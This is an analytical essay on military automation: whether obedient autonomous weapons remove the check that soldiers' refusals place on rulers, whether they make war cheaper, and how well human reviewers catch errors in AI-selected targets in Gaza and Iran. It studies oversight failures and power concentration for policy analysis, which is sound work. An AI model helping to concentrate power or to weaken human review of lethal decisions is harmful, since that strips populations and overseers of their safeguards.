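*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 cases from 1946 to 2014 in which a dictator turned to the army when the police could not contain mostly peaceful mass protests. In the table, "shift of loyalty" means that the army declined to use large-scale force or supported the protesters.

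| What the army did | Cases | Leader gone within a year | Democracy five years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale repression | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Shift of loyalty | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 1 of 5 with data |

Dictators often fell even when the army attacked the protesters. The army's choice was more closely associated with whether the country was a democracy five years later. Of the 15 countries where the army changed sides, 12 were democracies by then, compared with 5 of the 19 where it used force. Armies may be more willing to refuse to attack protesters in countries that are already close to democracy, which would explain some of the gap.

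Croissant and colleagues also treat top commanders as deciding for the whole army. In China in 1989, a few soldiers reportedly fraternised with the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square, but no intact unit joined them. If generals usually decide, replacing ordinary soldiers with machines might change less than giving the ruler direct control of the weapons, which would bypass the generals as well. Still, generals have to consider whether their troops would obey when they make that decision.

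Armed people who can disobey their rulers can also replace them. Four of the six coups in the table put a new dictator in power. In a recent example from Madagascar, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT joined protests against President Andry Rajoelina on 11 October 2025, after announcing that they would refuse any order to shoot demonstrators, according to AFP's *Madagascar army unit claims control, president says power-grab underway* (2025). CAPSAT told other units to refuse too, DW's *Madagascar* (2025) reports, and on 12 October it claimed control of the whole military. Two days later its commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, led troops to the presidency to announce that the armed forces were taking over the country. Some protesters welcomed the takeover, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

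A perfectly obedient automated army would have prevented that coup, but it might also have fired on the crowd. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, so reducing the danger from disobedient officers would be a real benefit. However, such an army would also make whoever gives it orders more dangerous.

### A refusal in Seoul and a massacre in Iran

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could vote to end it. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes what several officers did next. Military helicopters needed permission to cross Seoul's airspace, and Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes later than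 they would have without his refusals. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly stands. By 01:02 enough lawmakers had arrived to vote to end martial law.

Other soldiers obeyed as little as they could. A brigade commander kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians, according to The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025). The Korea Times (2024) reported that soldiers sent to take the election commission's servers stalled, some by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store. All seven lawyers in the military counterintelligence command's legal office had objected to seizing the servers.

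The national police chief did send officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court later found that he knew Yoon's orders were unlawful, according to Newsday. But even he did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers, Won writes. In February 2026 a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*.

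Much of this resistance consisted of asking questions, waiting and working slowly. Engineers could program a drone to reject certain orders, but it would be much harder to make one stall because something about an order seems wrong. If software had cleared flights over Seoul by checking for a valid authorisation code, it might have approved the helicopters' first request at 22:46.

Today's automated weapons could not have done most of what Yoon wanted, though. His orders were to remove lawmakers, make arrests and seize computers. An attack drone can kill people at the door of a parliament but can't carry anyone out, so it would be most useful to a ruler prepared to kill openly.

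Iran's rulers had people willing to shoot protesters for them. UN News (2026) reported that protests over the collapse of the currency began on 28 December 2025 and spread to at least 46 cities, and that there was an order for a "decisive" crackdown without restraint. On the evening of 8 January, the country's internet and mobile connections went down. Amnesty International found that members of the Revolutionary Guards and their Basij battalions, the police and plain-clothes agents took part in the crackdown. Security forces fired rifles and shotguns from streets and rooftops, often at people's heads and torsos, and killed most of their victims on 8 and 9 January.

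The government put the number of dead at 3,117. HRANA, a human rights news agency, had confirmed 7,015 deaths by mid-February, including 214 members of the security forces. *Country bulletin Iran*, a British government document, cites a count of 42,324 arrests by 28 January.

A ruler's dependence on thousands of armed people may therefore not protect a population at all. Repression was also the most common response among the 40 armies that Croissant and colleagues studied. A ruler who has chosen his security forces carefully and treated them well may have little need for machines. But in Iran the ruler gave the order and the forces obeyed, so that case can't show how many crackdowns other rulers decided against because they doubted their troops. Automation would make those crackdowns more likely.

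### Fewer units or surer ones

Automation might make a ruler's plan more likely to succeed by reducing the number of people who must obey. Suppose a plan works only if all 50 units obey, and each obeys with probability 0.95 whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If machines let the ruler carry out the same plan with three units, each just as likely to obey as before, the chance rises to about 86%, roughly 11 times as high.

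The result depends heavily on assuming that every unit is essential. If the ruler could lose any five of the 50 and still succeed, the plan would work about 96% of the time, more often than a plan that needs all of three units. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. A single refusal does the most damage when it comes from someone who can't be replaced, such as the officer who controls the airspace.

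Units also don't decide independently. In *Seizing power* (2014), Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He explains coups as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and that choosing the losing side is extremely dangerous. Each officer therefore tries to guess what the other officers will do. Singh found that successful plotters tended to be able to make themselves seem in control and their victory seem inevitable. When enough officers believe the coup will succeed, they join it, and it does succeed.

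Security forces facing an uprising seem to reason similarly, tending to join the side they expect to win. Christoph Dworschak found in 2020 that dividing them into specialised branches lowers the risk that some will join the opposition, although earlier research had found that dividing them raises it. According to Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?*, the reason for the division matters because it affects which side the forces expect to win.

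This changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose that nine times out of ten the ruler looks likely to win, and every unit obeys. The tenth time he looks likely to lose, and each unit independently has a 50% chance of obeying. Any given unit still obeys 95% of the time. But the chance that every unit obeys is now about 90% with 50 units and about 91% with three, so cutting the number of units barely helps the ruler.

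The number of people who could refuse orders is a poor measure of the protection they offer. More depends on what happens when troops are wavering and one visible refusal can lead to others. Machines could make a large difference then, because other units changing sides would not stop a drone from firing. If a ruler has even a modest force that is certain to fire, human units may expect him to win and obey him too. He might therefore need to automate only enough of the army to create that expectation.

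### The people machines still need

Drones need people to charge, repair and load them. Programmers update their software, intelligence staff supply target data, and foreign companies make many of the chips. Any of them could refuse, and a mutiny can begin outside the infantry. CAPSAT, the unit that mutinied in Madagascar, was made up of administrative and technical officers, according to AFP. In Seoul, some of the most effective resistance came from an airspace controller and from lawyers.

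But these refusals often work slowly. If technicians walk out, the drones they have already prepared can still fly, and a chip embargo may have no effect for months. Yoon's martial law lasted about six hours, and a stock of charged and armed drones could operate that long with very little help. Technicians would have more power over a ruler who wanted to stay for years, unless machines took over their jobs too. Forethought assumes that machines eventually would, which requires far more from AI than finding and hitting a target does.

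Technicians may also not know what they are helping to do. The soldiers at the bridge in Seoul knew they were going to the parliament, but a mechanic who services border-patrol drones has no way of knowing that they will fly over a demonstration the next day. The few engineers who can send an update to every drone, however, could disable the whole force at once or take it over. Automation might therefore move the power to refuse from thousands of soldiers to a handful of engineers.

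## Does automation make war cheaper for strong states, or arm weak ones?

Even soldiers who obey every order can restrain a government, because voters care when soldiers die. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) argues that replacing soldiers with machines would weaken this restraint, so powerful countries would fight more often. A rival claim is that cheap autonomous weapons will help weak countries and armed groups most, by giving them firepower that only large militaries used to have. Both claims could be true, because they may apply to different weapons.

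### Wars without casualties

In a war against a much weaker country, an attacker that sent mostly machines would lose few people and face little anger at home. Between countries of similar strength, Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect machines to make it easier to start small clashes, which could then grow. Their argument doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, since they assume autonomous weapons will kill no more civilians than human soldiers do, though they consider this optimistic. Better weapons would make the problem worse, because they could replace more soldiers.

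Suppose machines halve an attacker's deaths in each war but leave the other side's unchanged. The attacker would lose as many people as before only if wars became twice as common, but any increase would kill more people on the other side. With fewer people on the battlefield, journalists and legislators would also find it harder to learn about war crimes.

*Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reviews scholars' disagreement about how much casualties restrain governments. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties grew, most steeply at first. Burk found that support for the intervention in Somalia had dropped before the battle that killed 18 American soldiers, though many people believe those deaths turned the public against it. Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler concluded that voters care about casualties but care more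 about whether they expect to win.

Casualties seem to restrain some autocracies very little. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite about 1.4 million dead and wounded, according to Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace. The site also cites Andreas Urbanski, who used to work on military hardware at Airbus and argues that Russia, China and Germany all need fighting machines because they are short of people. Automation might help Russia more by letting it keep fighting when recruits run out than by calming the public.

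### What the experiments found

Walsh and Schulzke asked 1,000 American adults to imagine being secretary of defense and choose between pairs of possible attacks, which varied at random in type of weapon, chance of success, risk to civilians and other details. People preferred drone strikes to attacks by ground troops, but had no significant preference for drones over crewed planes. Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans already think of pilots as safe, because the US has mostly fought enemies with few anti-aircraft weapons. If so, replacing a bomber with a drone would save a government little political trouble, and replacing infantry would save it much more.

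Europeans support drone strikes only slightly more than attacks by troops. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) reports a survey of 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany about a plan to attack al Qaeda bases in Yemen. On a seven-point scale, average support was 3.77 for an attack by paratroopers and 4.00 for one by drones. The difference is only about a ninth of a standard deviation, and it was not significant in Germany. Telling people explicitly that drones would put none of their country's soldiers at risk raised support only to 4.06.

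Even this small effect may not come from casualties. People who read that a government chose drones may infer that the target is too dangerous for troops, and so imagine a different war from people who read about a ground attack. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) reports three experiments that tried to prevent this inference by telling people that the weather had determined the choice. Support was then the same for drones and ground troops. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) also found that robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russians' support for a military intervention.

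Military officers reacted much more strongly. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) told 78 officers that a hostile state was developing chemical weapons and that the US planned to destroy the factory. Each officer read about one type of force. For every type, the enemy had a 50% chance of attacking the force, and the mission had a moderate chance of success. Lin-Greenberg also gave the scenario to 303 members of the American public.

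| Force in the plan | Officers who would launch | Public who would launch |
|---|---|---|
| Ground troops | 8% | 61% |
| Crewed bombers | 31% | 52% |
| Drones | 63% | 57% |

The differences among the public were not statistically significant. Each group of officers had only 25 to 27 people, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 8% and 63% is unlikely to be due to chance. A third of the officers who read about drones mentioned the low risk to American forces in explaining their answers. Automation might therefore weaken restraint more within the military than among voters, which would matter greatly because officers advise leaders on whether an operation is worth the risk.

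These experiments are a better guide to public support for starting a war than for continuing one. Mueller found that support fell as real soldiers died over months and years, whereas participants in the experiments read about a hypothetical raid. Walsh and Schulzke point out that US drone strikes outside traditional combat zones grew under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama with little criticism from Congress. The argument about casualties may apply best to a long series of small strikes, since no single strike is important enough to cause a public debate.

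Fewer deaths might also stop small clashes from growing. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did almost nothing. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels, attacked a Turkish supply convoy in Syria and announced sanctions. Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones make states more likely to begin military operations but less likely to escalate them. Russia's two responses fit that conclusion, but it may also have reacted more strongly the second time because a jet is far more expensive than a drone, or because this was the second incident within weeks.

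Most of this research is about drones that people fly from a distance, which already keep their pilots safe. Making such a drone autonomous lets the attacker use more drones at once and keep using them when the enemy jams the radio link, but it saves no more of the attacker's own lives. Autonomy could therefore let an attacker strike enemies with modern electronic defences while losing almost none of its own troops, as it already can against poorly armed militants.

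### What the public objects to

Civilian deaths reduce support for an attack much more than safety for soldiers increases it. When Alparone and colleagues told respondents that drone strikes had often killed civilians, support fell by more than a point, over four times the advantage in support that drones had over paratroopers. Johns and Davies found in four experiments in the US and Britain that higher civilian death tolls always lowered support for using force. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would still lose support for killing civilians, unless the lack of witnesses allowed it to hide the deaths.

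According to *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Americans' support for autonomous weapons also depends heavily on whether they think the weapons make more errors than systems that people operate. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in the US, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people's views similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. If autonomous weapons become more accurate than soldiers, this source of opposition may shrink.

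Only some of the opposition is to automation itself. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 to 7, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous defence system was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the UK, at 3.89. An autonomous weapon for attacking other countries might have scored lower.

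Support for the six uses depended most on people's general opinion of AI. Support rose by 0.45 points for each one-point increase in how beneficial people thought AI was for society, and by 0.17 points for each one-point increase in hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system, but not for the six uses as a whole. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rival countries to build it anyway.

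Jungherr and colleagues measured correlations and did not vary how many of a country's own soldiers might die, so their survey can't directly test the argument about casualties. It does suggest that governments could automate much of their military without broad public opposition.

The RAND study used game theory to model two major powers confronting each other over a third country. It concluded that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving an attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of fighting or increasing its political benefits. None of these effects is certain, but each could make war more attractive to leaders even if the public were unenthusiastic about fighting or indifferent to casualties.

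### How far the weapons have spread

Geneva Academy's *New Report Highlights Risks Posed by Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (2024) introduces Leif Monnett's study of what determines which kinds of autonomous weapons spread, who gets them and how quickly. These kinds must be considered separately because their prices differ enormously. Simmons-Edler and colleagues put the Valkyrie, an American uncrewed jet with a range of 3,000 miles, at $2 million to $5 million. That is cheap for a combat aircraft, but the same money would buy roughly 4,500 to 11,000 of Ukraine's $448 drones with terminal guidance.

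Few countries used to have armed drones. Alparone and colleagues list the first three as the US in 2001, Israel in 2004 and the UK in 2008, and count fifteen more by 2016. By February 2022, more than 100 countries and armed groups had drones of some kind, and Iran, Turkey and China were supplying them to others. Vision of Humanity counts 364 drone strike events worldwide in 2018 and more than 42,000 in 2025, though much of that growth presumably comes from the war in Ukraine.

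Ukraine is the best example of a weaker country gaining from cheap drones, which it has used to hold off a much larger army. But it has wealthy allies and a large industry of its own, which most weak countries lack. The government in Tripoli depended on Turkey for the Kargu-2, the weapon its allies used.

Criminal groups have learned to use drones too. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. In 2025 Ukrainian investigators were looking into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly first-person-view drones. The attacks had become common long before those reports, so training in Ukraine can't explain the original increase.

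Kempkey and colleagues emphasise that human skill, such as how to avoid countermeasures, has spread from war zones so far, but knowledge of AI has not. The cartels' attacks are therefore much stronger evidence that cheap drones help armed groups than that autonomous ones do. Autonomy could still help these groups a great deal by replacing some of that skill. A cartel that now has to train a pilot for months, or send one to a foreign war, might only need someone who can mark a target on a screen.

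Many weaker forces rely on foreign governments for weapons, which gives those governments some control. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in Sudan's war and describe countries in the Sahel changing their foreign backers. A backer can stop deliveries if it dislikes how a force fights. But it may have less time to intervene if autonomous weapons speed up the fighting, and it can't recall software that the force has already copied.

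### Who controls the parts

Even if many groups can assemble drones, a few countries control much of what goes into them. China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets used in drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity, and has tightened its export controls on rare earth minerals since 2025. A quadcopter has four motors, so a country that makes five million quadcopters a year needs 20 million motors. A militia that wants 500 quadcopters needs only 2,000 motors, which it could probably buy as ordinary consumer goods. China's control of magnets is thus a much greater threat to a country fighting a large war than to a small armed group.

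More than 80,000 components in about 1,900 American weapons systems depend on minerals that China controls. China also has a large lead in manufacturing. Its factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, about nine times as many as American factories did. If wars come to depend on replacing millions of lost machines, that lead could matter more than having the best individual weapon.

Chip production is concentrated too, but chips are small and easy to smuggle or resell. Russia's use of Nvidia computers in its drones shows that a country can obtain foreign chips despite sanctions. Software spreads even more easily because it can be copied. Leading Chinese AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them, and Alibaba's Qwen models have had more than a billion downloads. Simmons-Edler and colleagues think it is futile to try to stop autonomous weapons from spreading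 by restricting hardware or software. But a general-purpose model isn't enough for a drone to recognise a camouflaged tank. Developers also need suitable images, and countries at war have far more of them than anyone else.

The networks that coordinate weapons are probably the hardest part for a weak force to copy. By May 2025 the Pentagon's contracts with the software company Palantir for the Maven Smart System had reached about $1.3 billion. In the war with Iran, US forces carried out 900 strikes in the first 12 hours with Maven's help. They could do this because they also had satellites, aircraft, munitions and secure communications, which an armed group that obtained the software would mostly lack.

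### Which claim fits which weapon

Small, short-range drones do most to arm the weak. They are cheap, their parts are easy to get in small numbers, and a few can threaten a convoy or a police station. A rich country gains less from them politically, because someone still has to bring them within range of the enemy.

Long-range attack drones can help a middle-sized country such as Ukraine strike a stronger one, but producing thousands of them takes factories or a generous ally. Uncrewed combat aircraft and large coordinated fleets mostly favour rich states. Wars fought with them would be closest to those that Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear, although the experiments suggest that they would spare governments little political trouble where crewed aircraft are already safe. They would make a greater difference against an enemy that can shoot planes down.

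The argument that automation makes war easier for strong states by reducing their casualties would apply best to robots that could replace infantry, since occupying a country exposes soldiers to danger for years. But such robots are a long way from working. Vision of Humanity cites Stanford researchers who found that AI-powered robots fail nine in ten everyday tasks, and searching a house full of frightened people is much harder than most of those.

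The spread of cheap drones could also expose rich states to some of the casualties they hope to avoid. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that people who can't kill an invader's soldiers on the battlefield may turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians. Small drones would make such attacks easier and threaten the technicians and guards at the invader's bases. A government might therefore start a war expecting almost no losses and then lose people far from the front.

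## Do people who approve machine-selected targets still exercise judgement?

Software such as Maven can propose targets much faster than people can study them. In the American and Israeli militaries, a person still has to approve each target. Experiments suggest that reviewers reject some of a machine's proposals but can miss many of its mistakes when they have no independent way to check them. Reports from Gaza and Iran suggest that some reviewers had too little time or relied on the same outdated information as the software.

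### How approval can become a formality

A proper review uses evidence beyond the recommendation, such as recent images of a building or reports on who lives there. Checking that evidence takes time, and software can multiply the number of targets while the number of reviewers stays the same. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) compares a hypothetical human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 in a day, about 180 times the rate. At that rate, the same team that used to spend eight hours on each target would have less than three minutes.

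Reviewers may also be unable to tell why the software chose a target. If a system gives a man a score of 87%, a reviewer can't tell from the score alone whether it came from phone calls to militants or from a change of address. Language models can explain their choices in words, but *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) warns that these models present mistakes in fluent, confident prose, so an untrained operator may find them hard to distinguish from reliable recommendations.

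A system that is usually right can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research that found people showed more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has approved 200 sound targets in a row has little reason to expect that the next one is a school. Air-defence crews have trusted faulty systems in this way, and people have died as a result.

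Reviewers could lose skill as well. Analysts who build a case from raw intelligence learn what weak evidence looks like, but those who only approve finished cases may not. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related danger it calls "moral deskilling". This danger is plausible, but short experiments can't show what years of approving machine-selected targets would do to someone's judgement.

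Fear of blame could push reviewers either way. Suppose the software flags a man, an officer rejects him as a target, and he later kills soldiers. The records will show that the officer overruled the software. If the officer instead approves the target and the man turns out to be a civilian, the officer can say he followed the system's advice. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders could escape moral responsibility by treating AI as responsible for decisions. But Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make it safer to refuse. The effect on reviewers probably depends largely on whether the army investigates civilian deaths as seriously as missed targets.

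### A day with 1,000 targets

Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets in a day and reviewers spend 20 minutes on each. That takes 333 person-hours, or about 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could get through the list in under six hours.

Suppose also that 100 of the targets are wrong, and that the reviewers catch 25 of these and approve the other 975 targets. Of the approved targets, 75 are wrong, so the review has reduced the error rate only from 10% to 7.7%. To reduce it to 1%, the reviewers would have to catch 91 of the 100 mistakes.

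Rejecting more targets doesn't necessarily help. If the reviewers also turned down 100 valid targets, 75 of the 875 they approved would be wrong, or 8.6%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless either, because the software may nearly always be right. The most useful number is the share of wrong targets that reviewers catch. An army could measure it by secretly adding false targets to the list, as airports test screeners by adding images of guns to X-rays of luggage.

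### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from a plane's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then received advice attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

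Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice would contradict someone's first answer about half the time, so participants probably switched in nearly half of the disagreements. They switched more often when the task was harder. When the survey described the adviser as well trained and tested, they followed a human slightly more often than an AI, so much of the switching may be deference to advice in general.

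People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

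| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people whom the robot contradicted did worse than chance. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and the researchers had reminded them that errors could kill children. But participants never learned whether earlier answers were right, so they had little chance to discover the robot's advice was worthless. They were also students and members of the public doing a memory test, which Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge is nothing like real military targeting.

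Soldiers may be harder to mislead. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages are low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the chance of following it, as estimated by a statistical model, was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

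Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. They treat this as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine even when it is reliable. The figure is probably far too high, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of rounds, which should give about 519 trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed.

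The experiment closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a military targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information removed this difference, and that the team found no evidence of automation bias.

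That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But these results concern willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a wrong target. A reviewer could distrust every recommendation and still not notice that one of the targets is a clinic. More detail might also make people approve bad targets as readily as good ones. And people may be more careful in a study than at the end of a long shift in a war.

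In Australia, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to act as gunners protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of a stranger and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI-style labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly, even among the last 27 trainees, who watched blurred footage. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

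Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that they trusted AI more if it was precise, served non-lethal purposes and remained under some human control. Surveys like this are weaker evidence than tests of behaviour, because people may not know how they would act under pressure.

These results differ partly because the tasks do. People deferred to the advice most often when the evidence had vanished from the screen, while labels made no clear difference when gunners could see what a stranger was holding. Someone approving a target in another country sees it only through intelligence, some of which the software may have selected, so the experiment with vanishing pictures may be the better guide. But the advice in that experiment was wrong about half the time, as it was in the aircraft test. Real targeting software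 should be right far more often, which would give reviewers better reason to trust it but less practice at catching its mistakes.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's two best-known targeting systems are the Gospel, which recommends places to attack, such as tunnels and rocket launchers, and Lavender, which gives people a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group. The NZ Herald reports that an intelligence analyst vets recommended military targets, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a target bank. A former military leader who worked on the systems said that soldiers using them could do a week's work in 30 minutes.

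The most serious allegations come from an April 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which *Human-in-the-loop Dilemmas* (Sharma, 2024) examines. Israeli intelligence officers told the journalists that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Jessica Dorsey, a legal scholar cited by Küsters and Conradie, says only around 90% of the targets were legitimate military targets.

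If an error rate of about 10 percent applied to the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants, though the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list. Approving all 37,000 as targets would take about 206 person-hours at 20 seconds each, compared with more than 12,000 at 20 minutes each. Checking that the target is a man would catch the mistake if a woman had borrowed a militant's phone, but not if another man had.

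The Israeli military disputes this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine every target independently. A legal analysis quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes the Gospel as a tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later Washington Post reporting, they argue that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept.

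Even if they are right, the reviewers may have had little control. If commanders decide to treat everyone who scores above 70% as a militant, they are deciding how many innocent people they are willing to kill by mistake, and a reviewer who carefully follows the rule can't undo that decision. A single decision to lower the threshold can add thousands of people to the list. Humans still exercise judgement, but they are the few people who set the rule. Publishing how many recommendations reviewers rejected, and why, would help outsiders tell whether the reviewers also had a real say.

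Software that made no mistakes could still weaken restraint. Shereshevsky points out that the laws of war allow armies to attack lawful targets but don't require them to. Armies have left many such targets alone, partly for moral or practical reasons and partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. If software increases that capacity, reviewers may check whether each attack is lawful without asking whether it is worth making. He notes that this argument is theoretical, and that armies in a bitter urban war might have caused similar destruction without AI.

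### Maven and the war with Iran

Before the war with Iran, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had needed more than 2,000 people and the corps needed only 20, according to Kahn and colleagues. Some of the people Maven replaces might have noticed mistakes.

At 20 minutes per target, reviewing the 900 strikes of the war's first 12 hours would have taken 300 person-hours, or 25 people working all 12 hours without a break. Planners had probably studied many of those targets before the war began, so the pace of the strikes doesn't prove that anyone hurried the approvals. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites news reports that American forces also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, within Maven to assess intelligence and plan strikes.

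On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but his account draws on a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The review found that flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed.

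Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the US military opened an investigation in March but had not published the results by late October. That month the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision.

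Some early claims about AI's role went further than the evidence. In April, Küsters and Conradie called it "increasingly certain" that Claude had identified the school as a target, though one of the two articles they cited was a Guardian piece headlined "AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing". Findings reported since then describe several failures, and old intelligence could have misled analysts with or without a language model.

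A person's approval is little protection if the person relies on the same outdated images that the software used. A newer picture of the school, or an analyst who knew the town, would have had a better chance of preventing the strike. Erfan writes that the military had gutted its office for protecting civilians and relied on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. If so, it had weakened the checks most likely to catch this mistake.

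Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could work well if they use newer or different data, but they will tend to confirm the same mistakes if they draw on the same files.

### Would people do better without the software?

People also make fatal targeting mistakes without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to locate a Yugoslav military supply agency but picked the wrong building, and the databases that should have exposed the error didn't have the embassy's new address. People can also cause deaths by overruling a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the ship's correct identification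 of it.

An error rate of 7.7%, as in the example of 1,000 targets, might therefore be an improvement. If analysts working alone would get 15% of their targets wrong, the software would have roughly halved the error rate. But if those analysts could find only 20 targets a day, they would approve three wrong ones, compared with 75 for the reviewers using software. The army could therefore kill many more people by mistake even though its targeting had become much more accurate.

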